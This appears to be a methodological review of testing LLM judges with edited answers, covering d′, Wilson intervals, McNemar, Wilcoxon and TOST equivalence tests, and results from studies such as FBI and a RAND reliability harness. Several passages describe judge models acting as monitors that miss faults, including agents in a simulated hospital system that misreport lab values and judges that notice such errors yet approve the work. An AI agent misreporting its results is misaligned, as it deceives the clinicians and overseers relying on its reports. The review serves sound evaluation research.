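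### Rates, score changes and d′

For each type of edit, the tester can now report the detection rate or the false reaction rate (for scores, only changes larger than ε count), along with the flip rate on identical runs. Two more figures are useful:

- **Mean score change:** the average of S(y′) − S(y). Rises and falls cancel out, so the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, should go with it.
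- **Rank correlation with severity:** how consistently the score falls as damage accumulates, calculated for each answer separately and then averaged.

If an answer scores 9, 8, 8, 6 and 5 as errors accumulate, Kendall's tau between the number of errors and the score is −0.95 rather than −1, because two scores are tied. Scores of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 would give −1 despite falling only 0.4 points in total, so readers have to interpret the correlation together with the size of the changes.

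Suppose two evaluators each judge 200 damaging edits and 200 surface edits. Evaluator A lowers its score after 120 of the damaging edits and 50 of the surface edits. Evaluator B lowers its score after 150 of the damaging edits and 110 of the surface edits.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False reaction rate | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Difference | 0.35 | 0.20 |
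| d′ | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.21 | −0.40 |

B detects more damage, but it also lowers its score for more than half of the harmless edits. The difference between the rates favours A, and so does d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. The theory treats each reaction as the result of comparing some amount of evidence with a threshold. An evaluator can detect more damage because it distinguishes damage better or only because it has a lower threshold. The formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

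d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the detection rate, F is the false reaction rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For A, z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.25) = −0.67, so d′ = 0.93. The threshold measure c is positive for an evaluator that tends not to react and negative for one that tends to react.

B's higher detection rate comes from its low threshold. According to the formulas, if A reacted to 55% of surface edits, as B does, it would detect about 85% of the damage, compared with B's 75%. If B reacted to only 25% of surface edits, as A does, it would detect about 45%, compared with A's 60%.

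To calculate d′, the tester must define a reaction the same way for both kinds of edit. A rise in score after a surface edit is a false reaction but not a mistaken report of damage, so the tester should count only falls and report rises separately.

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes d′ infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 200 out of 200 becomes 200.5 out of 201, or 99.75%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when measuring how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones.

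The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for damaging and surface edits. This may be wrong, since some errors are glaring and others subtle, while harmless edits may all look much alike. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of d′ for unequal spreads. It also describes an alternative, the area under the ROC curve, which does not require equal spreads. In an edit test, that area is the chance that a random damaging edit lowers the score more than a random surface edit does.

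### What small samples allow

If an evaluator detects 8 of 10 errors, its detection rate is 80%, but ten cases are too few to say much about how it would do on others. A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a measured rate p from n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

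| Errors detected | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |

An evaluator that does well on ten cases could be excellent or could be guessing. One that guesses between two texts has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 right. In a test with 20 types of edit and ten cases of each, it would do that well on about one type, on average.

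A perfect result on ten surface edits is no more conclusive. With no false reactions in ten cases, the interval still extends to 28%.

Evaluators A and B differ by 0.15 (0.35 versus 0.20). If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for this gap would run from about 0.02 to 0.28, so A's lead is probably real but could be small. Bootstrapping is better here because both evaluators judged the same edits. The tester draws a random sample of edits from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the gap, and repeats this several thousand times. If several edits come from the same original answer, their results are not independent, so the tester should draw whole answers with all their edits.

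### Paired tests

Comparing the results for each text and its own edited version controls for differences in difficulty between answers. This requires a record of which results belong to the same text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, kept the result for each problem but didn't match the results across conditions, so paired tests weren't possible.

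The standard test for pass-or-fail verdicts is the exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs whose verdict changed. Suppose that after 100 damaging edits, 12 verdicts change from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass. If the edits had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would be 3.5%. The shift towards failing is therefore significant at the usual 5% level.

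The test can also compare two evaluators, A and B, on the same edits. The tester counts the errors that only A detected and those that only B detected, and leaves out the ones that both detected or both missed.

For scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the size of the changes into account. The tester drops the pairs with no change, ranks the rest from the smallest change to the largest, and adds up the ranks of the falls and the rises separately. If four scores fall by 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 and one rises by 0.3, the falls have ranks 1, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 13, and the rise has rank 2. If falls and rises were equally likely, the ranks of the falls would add up to 13 or more 3 times in 32, or 9% of the time, so the result isn't significant.

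A permutation test uses the average change directly. If an edit has no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" are interchangeable. The tester swaps them at random within each pair thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average change is at least as large as the one originally observed.

Testing many types of edit makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each test would need a p-value below 0.25%. Holm's method is less strict and protects equally well against false alarms. It applies the 0.25% limit to the smallest p-value, then 5%/19 to the next, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. If the tests are only meant to find edits worth a closer look, the tester can use the Benjamini-Hochberg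 method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

### Showing that a score held

For surface edits, the tester needs to show instead that the score did not change, and a non-significant result can't show that. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect anything. If non-significance counted as proof of invariance, a tester could make any evaluator pass by using fewer edits.

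The usual solution is an equivalence test called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". The tester first sets a margin δ, the largest average change that would not matter in practice. One test checks whether the data rule out a fall of δ or more, and the other whether they rule out a rise of δ or more. With an average change d̄ and standard error SE (the standard deviation of the changes divided by √n), the two statistics are

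t₁ = (d̄ + δ)/SE

t₂ = (d̄ − δ)/SE

The score is equivalent within the margin if t₁ is above the critical value and t₂ is below its negative. That is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −δ and +δ.

Suppose the average change is −0.05 points, the standard deviation is 1 and the margin is 0.3. An ordinary t-test finds no significant change with either 20 or 200 edits. But with 20 edits, the 90% interval runs from −0.44 to 0.34, so a change larger than the margin is still possible. With 200 edits, it runs from −0.17 to 0.07, which establishes equivalence. If the true change is zero, a test with this margin and standard deviation needs about 95 edits for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. With a margin of 0.1, it needs about 860.

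*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used equivalence tests (TOST) to check that its surface edits left quality unchanged. Three people compared each of 250 pairs on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. The average ratings were all within 0.06 of 3. None differed significantly from 3, but the researchers also ran eight equivalence tests with a preset margin of 0.30, and all eight showed equivalence.

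Testers need to set the margin in advance, because a tester who picks it afterwards can always find one wide enough to succeed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin its data would support and presents it only as a limit on how large the effect could be.

Neither TOST nor a paired test can establish that individual scores stayed the same. If ten verdicts change from pass to fail and ten from fail to pass, the McNemar test gives a p-value of 1 although 20 verdicts changed. Likewise, score increases and decreases that cancel out could pass TOST. The tester should therefore also set a maximum for the false reaction rate and require the upper end of the rate's confidence interval to stay below that maximum. With a maximum of 5%, 3 reactions in 200 edits would pass because the interval ends at 4.3%, but 1 reaction in 50 edits would fail because the interval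 extends to 10.5%.

### A test of automated peer review

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, combined directional and equivalence tests in a large study. They took 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference, with the human reviews and the authors' replies, and made nine types of edit:

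- **Papers:** exaggerate the novelty, remove details of the methods, or add typos and disorder.
- **Reviews:** make the tone hostile, insert false criticisms, or change the recommendation to "strong reject".
- **Replies:** make the tone hostile, garble the writing, or leave out answers to major criticisms.

GPT-4o made most of the edits and also judged the results. As a reviewer, it received only the paper and gave scores from 1 to 4 for contribution, soundness and presentation, and an overall score from 1 to 10. As a meta-reviewer, it received the paper, reviews and reply, then gave an overall score and a decision. The researchers used the Wilcoxon test to look for changes in the scores. When they found no significant change, they ran the TOST equivalence test with margins of 0.5 for the four-point scores and 1.0 for the overall score.

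The table shows the reviewer's average score changes.

| Edit to the paper | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated novelty | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Missing methods | −0.02 | −0.00 | −0.00 | −0.07 |
| Typos and disorder | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.00 | −0.04 |

None of the edits significantly lowered the score it targeted. The edits to the methods averaged 11 per paper, yet the soundness score hardly changed. A hand check of 100 of these edits found that 99 had been made as intended, so botched edits can't explain the result.

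The only significant result in the 12 tests was a fall in the presentation score after the methods were cut. Li and colleagues call this the most significant finding and conclude that GPT-4o mistook a flaw in soundness for one in presentation. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the average fall rounds to zero and 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. The result also didn't recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

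They also credit the reviewer with some robustness because typos didn't affect its contribution and soundness scores. But typos didn't affect its presentation score either. Since an evaluator that barely reacts to anything will pass every invariance test, the unchanged scores may not show robustness.

The meta-reviewer's overall scores moved more, and often in the wrong direction. Damaging the paper raised them by 0.06 to 0.48 points, depending on the edit and on how much reasoning the prompt asked for. With 508 papers, even these small rises were statistically significant, but they were all well inside the margin of 1.0 that the researchers had chosen for "no meaningful difference".

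With a given prompt, the three kinds of damage to the papers raised the score by nearly the same amount, which suggests a common cause unrelated to the damage. Li and colleagues think GPT-4o may give higher scores to text it wrote. A control in which GPT-4o paraphrased the papers without damaging them would have tested this. Scoring the unedited papers repeatedly would also have helped, because a low baseline score in one run would make every edit seem to raise the score.

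Changing the reviewers' recommendations to "strong reject" had the largest effect. When the meta-reviewer gave no reasoning, its overall score fell by 1.65 points. When it first scored each quality separately, its overall score changed by only about 0.01, but the share of papers it rejected rose by 46 percentage points, which a tester who recorded only the scores would have missed.

The researchers count this as a failure of invariance, since the paper hadn't changed. This invariance relation is debatable, because a human meta-reviewer who saw several "strong reject" recommendations might reasonably become more doubtful about a paper, even if the accompanying comments were favourable.

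## What judge models miss when an answer gets worse

FBI, a test set that Doddapaneni and colleagues published in 2024, is a good baseline for missed errors. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then edited its own answers, and graduate students compared the edits with the originals. The finished set has 1,884 damaging edits in 22 categories and 516 harmless ones. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading. All five are now old, so the results don't describe today's judges.

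### How much damage the 2024 judges missed

The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's results with seven of the 11 prompts. The middle columns give the percentage of damaging edits it missed in long-form writing, factual answers, instruction following and reasoning. The last column gives the percentage of harmless edits it reacted to.

| Grading method | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
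|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73 | 67 | 71 | 22 | 17 |
| Score with explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 29 |
| Score with a rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 4 |
| Score with a named criterion and rubric | 86 | 76 | 77 | 37 | 3 |
| Choice between two answers | 73 | 52 | 83 | 36 | 7 |
| Choice with a named criterion and rules | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 28 |
| Score with a reference answer | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 37 |

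When the judge scores answers one at a time, a miss means the damaged answer scored at least as high as the original. When it chooses between the two, a miss means it didn't pick the original in both orders. When it has a reference answer, a miss means it gave the damaged answer full marks.

The paper's main finding is that judges missed over half of the quality drops on average. This was true for most of the prompts, but GPT-4-Turbo missed 48% with the best prompt for single scores, which asked for an explanation. Among usable verdicts with the same prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 57%, Claude 3 Opus 69% and Llama 3 70B about 76%.

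Showing the judge the original answer beside the damaged one helped surprisingly little. GPT-4-Turbo also missed 48% with its best pairwise prompt, although the strict rule about order makes the pairwise test harder.

### What the harmless edits add

Some of the 516 harmless edits were meant to make an answer worse, but the reviewers judged that they did not deserve a lower score. The others were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked a sample of them.

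Results on harmless edits cast doubt on Doddapaneni and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4-Turbo scored single answers better with simple prompts than with detailed ones. Across all four groups, the model detected about 51% of the damage with the simple prompt, which asked for an explanation, but also reacted to 29% of the harmless edits. With the detailed prompt, which named a criterion and gave a rubric, it detected 31% of the damage and reacted to 3% of the harmless edits. The gap between the two rates is 22 points for the simple prompt and 28 for the detailed one, and d′ is about 0.6 and 1.4 respectively.

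So the detailed prompt seems to have made GPT-4-Turbo less likely to change a score, but no worse at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. Much of this may be due to the coarse scale of 1 to 3 used in the rubric prompts.

### Errors named but not scored

Judges sometimes mentioned a mistake in their explanation but didn't lower the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to look for any reported error in the explanations for damaged answers whose scores hadn't fallen. With the simple prompt, it found a reported error in 140 of 904 cases (15%).

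With the simple prompt, GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score for 220 factual errors and mentioned a mistake in its explanations for another 21 answers, for a total of 241. When prompted to look for made-up facts, it lowered its score for only 127 but mentioned a mistake in another 111, for a total of 238. It therefore seems to have detected about the same number of errors with both prompts, but deducted points for fewer of them with the second. These counts are approximate, since GPT-3.5-Turbo may have misread some explanations or counted complaints about something other than the planted error.

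Newer judge models have also approved work despite noticing an error in it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital records system. In a review of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine had explanations acknowledging that a value the agent reported contradicted the patient's record. A tester who keeps only the scores can't tell whether a judge missed an error or noticed it and approved the work anyway.

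### Knowledge, close reading and missing text

FBI's results only partly support the natural expectation that errors requiring outside knowledge are the hardest to detect. The table gives the percentage of edits that GPT-4-Turbo missed when it scored an answer with an explanation, when it chose between two answers using a named criterion and rules, and when it had a reference answer.

| Damage | Alone | Side by side | With reference |
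|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 51 | 28 | 9 |
| Wrong number in a fact | 59 | 40 | 8 |
| Fact reversed | 46 | 27 | 0 |
| Arithmetic error | 23 | 27 | 4 |
| Wrong final answer after correct working | 44 | 34 | 1 |
| Spelling error | 80 | 93 | 14 |
| Fact removed | 64 | 87 | 52 |
| Events or ideas out of order | 75 | 97 | 66 |

GPT-4-Turbo missed about half of the wrong names when it saw the answer alone, but recognising these errors usually takes knowledge of the subject. It also missed 44% of the final answers that contradicted correct working, nearly twice its miss rate for arithmetic errors, even though spotting such a contradiction takes only close reading. It may have been giving credit for the working, because it mentioned a mistake in its explanation in 16 of the 43 misses. Credit for the working would justify a smaller deduction, but not an unchanged score.

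Some misses in FBI may not be the judge's fault, since one misspelling in a long answer may not be worth a point. Misses in the category for mistaken assumptions about the user's request are even harder to blame on the judge. In the side-by-side test, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the damaged answer in 65 of 81 pairs in this category, but at most twice in any other category. Either the added assumptions made these answers look more helpful, or many of the edits did less harm than the reviewers thought.

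Missing text is hard to catch for a different reason, because the judge has no wrong words to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and one containing a single error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

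Eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. When given one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

AbsenceBench, an earlier experiment outside medicine that Fox and colleagues cite, gave models both the original and the edited document. The models found insertions well but did far worse on deletions. Similarly, in FBI, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 52% of the answers with a fact removed, even when it had the complete answer as a reference. This difficulty with deletions may also help explain why GPT-4o hardly changed its soundness scores when Li and colleagues cut the methods from research papers.

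People don't seem to have the same weakness, at least in this task. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Rewording the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. Results improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. With a prompt that asked for both steps, the judge still caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial note-writing systems, reports that the same prompt caught 58.9% of omissions graded critical. This approach does especially badly when the removed fact also appears elsewhere in the note.

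### What a reference answer changes

In FBI's reference results, GPT-4-Turbo missed only 11% of factual errors and 4% of reasoning errors. But these results depend on a fixed pass mark, so a damaged answer could count as detected even if the undamaged one would have got the same score. For example, 72 of the 100 answers with spelling errors scored 9 out of 10. Some of those lost points may have had nothing to do with spelling, because 37% of answers with harmless edits also got less than full marks.

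Subtracting the reaction to harmless edits makes the comparison fairer, but it is still rough because FBI reports one rate for all its harmless edits rather than one for each group.

| Group | Detection minus harmless reactions, no reference | Detection minus harmless reactions, with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 14 points | 37 points |
| Facts | 17 points | 52 points |
| Instructions | 14 points | 14 points |
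| Reasoning | 46 points | 59 points |

The reference still helps a great deal with facts, where it supplies knowledge the judge may lack. It doesn't appear to help at all with instructions, plausibly because the judge already has them. The judge still has to notice when an answer ignores a requested order, and GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 80% of such answers even with the reference.

A reference answer can also make up for a weaker judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared how well cheap open-weight models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade mathematical proofs. Earlier work had found cheap judges about 10% less accurate than frontier ones. When every judge had a reference solution, the best cheap models were statistically no worse on pass-or-fail agreement, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. The judges in the EURECOM study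 were also open-weight models with reference answers, and they lowered their scores fairly steadily as errors accumulated.

Source documents can substitute for a reference answer. In Ghafouri's hospital simulation, an agent sometimes reported a laboratory value that differed from the one in the records. Ghafouri measured discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flagged minus the share of matching correct runs that it flagged. For misreported values, discrimination rose by 0.64 when the judges could see what the records system had returned, because they then had something to compare the reported value with.

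Giving judges more context doesn't always help, though. When Ghafouri also showed them the agent's own reasoning, their discrimination on misreported values fell by 0.18. The false value sometimes appeared in the reasoning too, and a judge may be more likely to accept a number it reads twice.

The reference also has to be right. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public datasets against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. A judge that compared new notes with these would penalise some correct statements and overlook some omissions.

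### Two tests of a small judge

Two papers from 2026 report poor results that depend heavily on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first, *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), uses a script to damage answers by cutting sentences from the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names or repeating sentences as padding. Padding makes an answer longer as well as worse, so it detects judges that reward length.

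KC used ten answers in each of four languages, applied every edit at two strengths, and showed the judge each pair in both orders. The judge was a version of Qwen compressed to run on a laptop.

| Language | Picked the original, ties excluded | Same verdict in both orders | Picked the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
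| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

The first column overstates the detection rate if there were any ties. It also combines the five edits, so it can't show whether wrong numbers were harder to detect than missing sentences.

KC argues that padding fools the judge more easily in Hindi than in English. The judge chose wrongly ten times in Hindi and three times in English, out of only 40 verdicts on ten answers in each language. The low agreement between answer orders in Swahili is a larger effect, but it comes from an equally small sample.

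KC combines accuracy, order effects and padding into a reliability score, which was 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. The text gives the gap as 23 points, but it is about 16.

It is also unclear whether every edit makes the answer worse. KC says the labels are correct "by construction", but a script can't change the numbers in an answer that has none. The script finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. If some edits changed little or nothing, the judge had no reason to prefer the original, and differences between languages could partly reflect differences between the edits.

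In the second test, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) sampled 500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by clinicians, and chose one criterion for each. Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. Qwen judged each response separately, and 493 pairs were usable.

| Verdicts | Pairs | Share |
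|---|---|---|
| Passed the good response, failed the bad one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the good response, passed the bad one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

Qwen passed 59% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, which is only a little better than guessing. Random verdicts at those two pass rates would have left about 177 pairs judged as intended and 79 reversed, which is close to the actual result. The models ran at temperature 1, and noise alone could produce about as many reversals as the 88 observed, so these don't show that Qwen misunderstood the criteria.

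Mistral's errors may account for part of the failure. One criterion in the paper requires a standard second-line drug class and a correct starting dose. A model with seven billion parameters may get the dose wrong, in which case both responses fail and Qwen's verdicts are correct. But such errors can't easily explain the whole result. Even if they accounted for every pair in which both responses were marked as failing, Qwen would have been right on only 186 of the other 381 pairs, or 49%. For Qwen to have been right on 90% of the valid pairs, about 58% of all the pairs would have had to be invalid, even though the researchers had inspected them by hand.

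So the small judge is probably responsible for much of the shortfall. Running a stronger judge on the same pairs would help settle this. A high score would mean that most of the pairs were good and the problem was Qwen.

Bagaria and colleagues also left the response unchanged and had Mistral reverse the criterion. Qwen changed its verdict as intended for only 16.8% of responses by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama. These figures are harder to interpret, because reversing a criterion doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. A response that mentions no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose". For Gemma's responses, Qwen marked both versions of the criterion as unmet in 82.4% of cases, and some of those verdicts may have been correct.

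### Results on newer judges

Stronger open-weight models do much better than Qwen2.5-7B when given the evidence. Ghafouri tested six judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 416 faulty agent runs. Given the records and the agent's actions and reasoning, the judges had an overall discrimination of 0.75. They flagged an average of 99% of wrong units, 98% of actions on the wrong patient and 93% of doses ten times too high or too low. But they flagged only 49% of misreported values, which take no medical knowledge to detect when the correct value is in the record.

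A high detection rate can again hide false alarms. The judges flagged 95% of runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, but they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs, because discrimination for that fault was no higher than 0.74. Medical training didn't help MedGemma 27B, which missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size, missed none.

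*C2-Faith* (2026) found a similar problem with judges of written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most inserted errors but also flagged 29.6% of unedited reasoning chains, so o4-mini was the better judge overall. The paper also tested judges on chains with steps deleted, and DeepSeek's scores barely tracked how much was missing when only a few steps were gone.

The two studies differ on how much combining judges helps. In *C2-Faith*, the judges tended to miss different errors, and the paper estimates that a combination could detect over 98% of errors. Ghafouri's six judges mostly missed the same ones, so combining them raised discrimination only from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85.

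The evidence for the frontier models of 2026 is patchier. None of these studies reran FBI's edits on one, so they don't show whether its miss rate of about half still applies or whether the problem has gone away.

The best-supported finding is that current models catch most factual errors when they have a source to check against. GPT-5.4 and the other judges in Selvam and Ghosh's study did so, as did GLM-5.2 after Ballı repaired the faulty test set. Neither study tested how well these models detect factual errors from memory alone, which most of FBI tested.

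Even the best reviewing system in Nguyen and colleagues' study missed more than half of the small mathematical edits. *SnapJudge* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate, from 0 to 10, how much work a proof would take to correct. Proofs in which human reviewers had found a flaw averaged 7.08, and proofs they had called correct averaged 4.23. A flawed proof got a higher rating than a correct one 81% of the time.

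This is encouraging, but the test had only 17 flawed proofs and 13 sound ones. The flaws were also naturally occurring, so the flawed and sound proofs came from different papers and may have differed in other ways.

Detection rates for frontier judges on inserted coding errors are hard to find. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) has a good design for measuring them. One of its edits makes a program fail only when a number grows too large for 32 bits, which is easy to miss because the program still works on small inputs. The matching harmless edits add a comment or change "i++" to "++i" in a loop where the two do the same thing. The main analysis keeps only the 1,507 of 2,220 cases in which the judge gave the original program a score of at least 0.5, because if a judge has already failed a correct program, failing the damaged copy is no evidence that it found the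 bug.

Padding is the one change that some newer judges may penalize too heavily. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gave judges correct answers with extra text around them. GPT-5.4 scored these 4.80 out of 5 on average, but one Gemini Flash model gave 3.80 and one Gemini Pro model only 1.20. The Pro model had also marked exact copies of the correct answer down to 4.15, so length wasn't its only problem. A judge like this would easily pass KC's padding test because it would prefer the shorter answer, but it might also reject a long, correct answer.

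## What moves judge models when the substance is unchanged

Judge models can react to edits that leave an answer's substance unchanged, even when they miss edits that damage it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) presents an early catalogue of these reactions in its CALM framework, which lists 12 types of bias and uses GPT-4o to write a biased version of each answer so that testers can see whether the judge's verdict changes. Later studies look more closely at particular edits, including changes to layout, spelling, framing and polish.

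### Layout, paraphrase and length

In March 2026, Dev and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published the Judge Reliability Harness, along with experiments their abstract calls preliminary. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on answers from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, and graded school essays in the PERSUADE collection on a scale of 1 to 6.

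GPT-4o-mini made the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and the researchers reviewed the results. Three edits changed only the layout, by adding or removing blank lines, inserting clusters of spaces within lines, or indenting lines. Other edits paraphrased the text, lengthened it or shortened it. A "label flip" rewrote an answer to reverse the correct verdict. The researchers also resubmitted unchanged copies.

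The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over all four judges. We assume that the paper numbers its three layout tests in the order it describes them.

| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 68.2% | 83.3% | 37.5% |
| Blank lines | 61.7% | 72.5% | 35.0% |
| Extra spaces | 55.0% | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| Indentation | 50.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
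| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 76.7% | 65.0% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | not reported | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Label flip | 63.3% | 50.0% | not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes hurt reliability more than wording changes. The HarmBench and essay results fit this, but on FORTRESS the judges did better after every layout edit than after a paraphrase.

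The first row is a bigger problem for their conclusion. The judges gave the expected grade to only 37.5% of unchanged copies of the essays, about as low as after layout edits. Either the judges' grades vary a lot from run to run, or the expected grades were often not the ones these judges would give. In both cases, the judges would fail the layout tests even if layout had no effect on them.

The HarmBench results seem to support the conclusion better, because average scores for all three layout edits were below those for the unchanged copies. But Llama 4 Maverick gave the expected verdict on 38% of the unchanged copies and 93% of the copies with extra spaces. The spaces are unlikely to have helped it that much, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

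The label flip is a damage test, and on FORTRESS the judges did no better than chance. This result would be alarming if all the edits were valid, but turning a safe answer into a violation requires GPT-4o-mini to write something harmful, and it may not have fully done so. The researchers did review these edits, however, and accepted them without changes.

### What ten cases can support

Dev and colleagues used ten cases per test for these benchmarks, although most of the HarmBench percentages only make sense with 15 cases. If a judge passes 4 of 10, the 95% interval for its underlying pass rate is 17% to 69%. Averaging over four judges reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because all four judged the same texts.

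Ten cases are enough to reveal a judge that fails most of the time on edits it should ignore, but not to rank the judges or show that indentation does more harm than blank lines. Small inconsistencies also matter more with so few cases. For example, the paper's text gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 40% on paraphrased essays, but its summary table lists 50% as the lowest score on that test and 40% as the lowest for paraphrases on FORTRESS.

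After a rough correction for guessing, the judges' results on six-level essay grades don't stand out from their results on yes-or-no verdicts. Across all the tests, they averaged about 65% on HarmBench and 70% on FORTRESS, which use yes-or-no verdicts, and 48% on the essays. Dev and colleagues attribute the difference to the essay scale. But a judge that guesses will be right half the time with two options and a sixth of the time with six. Rescaling the averages so that guessing scores 0% and perfection scores 100% gives about 30% for HarmBench, 41% for FORTRESS and 37% for the essays. The correction is crude because it assumes that a guesser picks every score equally often.

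An exact match is also a strict standard for a six-level grade. In another test, GPT-4o-mini wrote essays meant to earn each of the six grades. The judges gave the intended grade 68% of the time, but their average errors were 0.23 to 0.48 of a grade, so most of the misses must have been small.

### Agent transcripts

Dev and colleagues also tested verdicts on AI agents, using transcripts of multi-step tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. Here they edited the transcripts to try to change the verdict. One model planned changes to particular messages and another made them, so that 16 transcripts broke the grading rules and 16 satisfied them. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this test because Sonnet's written reasoning often disagreed with the score it returned.

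| Judge | Improved transcripts | Degraded transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.75% (15 of 16) | 68.75% (11 of 16) |
| GPT-4o | 93.75% (15 of 16) | 87.5% (14 of 16) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.75% (15 of 16) | 87.5% (14 of 16) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% (12 of 16) | 87.5% (14 of 16) |

These figures suggest that Opus tends to miss violations and Gemini tends to flag transcripts that no longer contain one, but the evidence about Opus is weak. Opus caught only three fewer degraded transcripts than each of the other judges. Even if it caught none that they missed, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25. If the improved and degraded transcripts were independent sets, chance would also produce a gap between them at least as wide as Opus's about 17% of the time.

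Reviewers also edited the two sets unequally, changing 14 of the 16 degraded transcripts but only 2 of the improved ones, mainly because GPT-4o's safeguards limited how much it would degrade a transcript. Opus may be bad at spotting subtle violations in long transcripts, but it would take a larger test to find out.

### Spelling and punctuation

Dev and colleagues suggest that typos are more likely to disrupt judges than changes of meaning, although none of their tests added typos. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did add typos, in a much larger study. It tested whether messy text makes judges that measure social bias report more of it.

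Each of Ryu and colleagues' 3,822 items pairs a description of two named people with a question that invites a stereotype. In one, two employees are working a double shift and one is exhausted by noon. The question is who lacked the stamina. A language model wrote a response, and the judge had to decide whether it pointed to the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues count a switch in the judge's verdict from "neither" to one of the two people as bias that the noise fabricated, and a switch the other way as bias that it erased.

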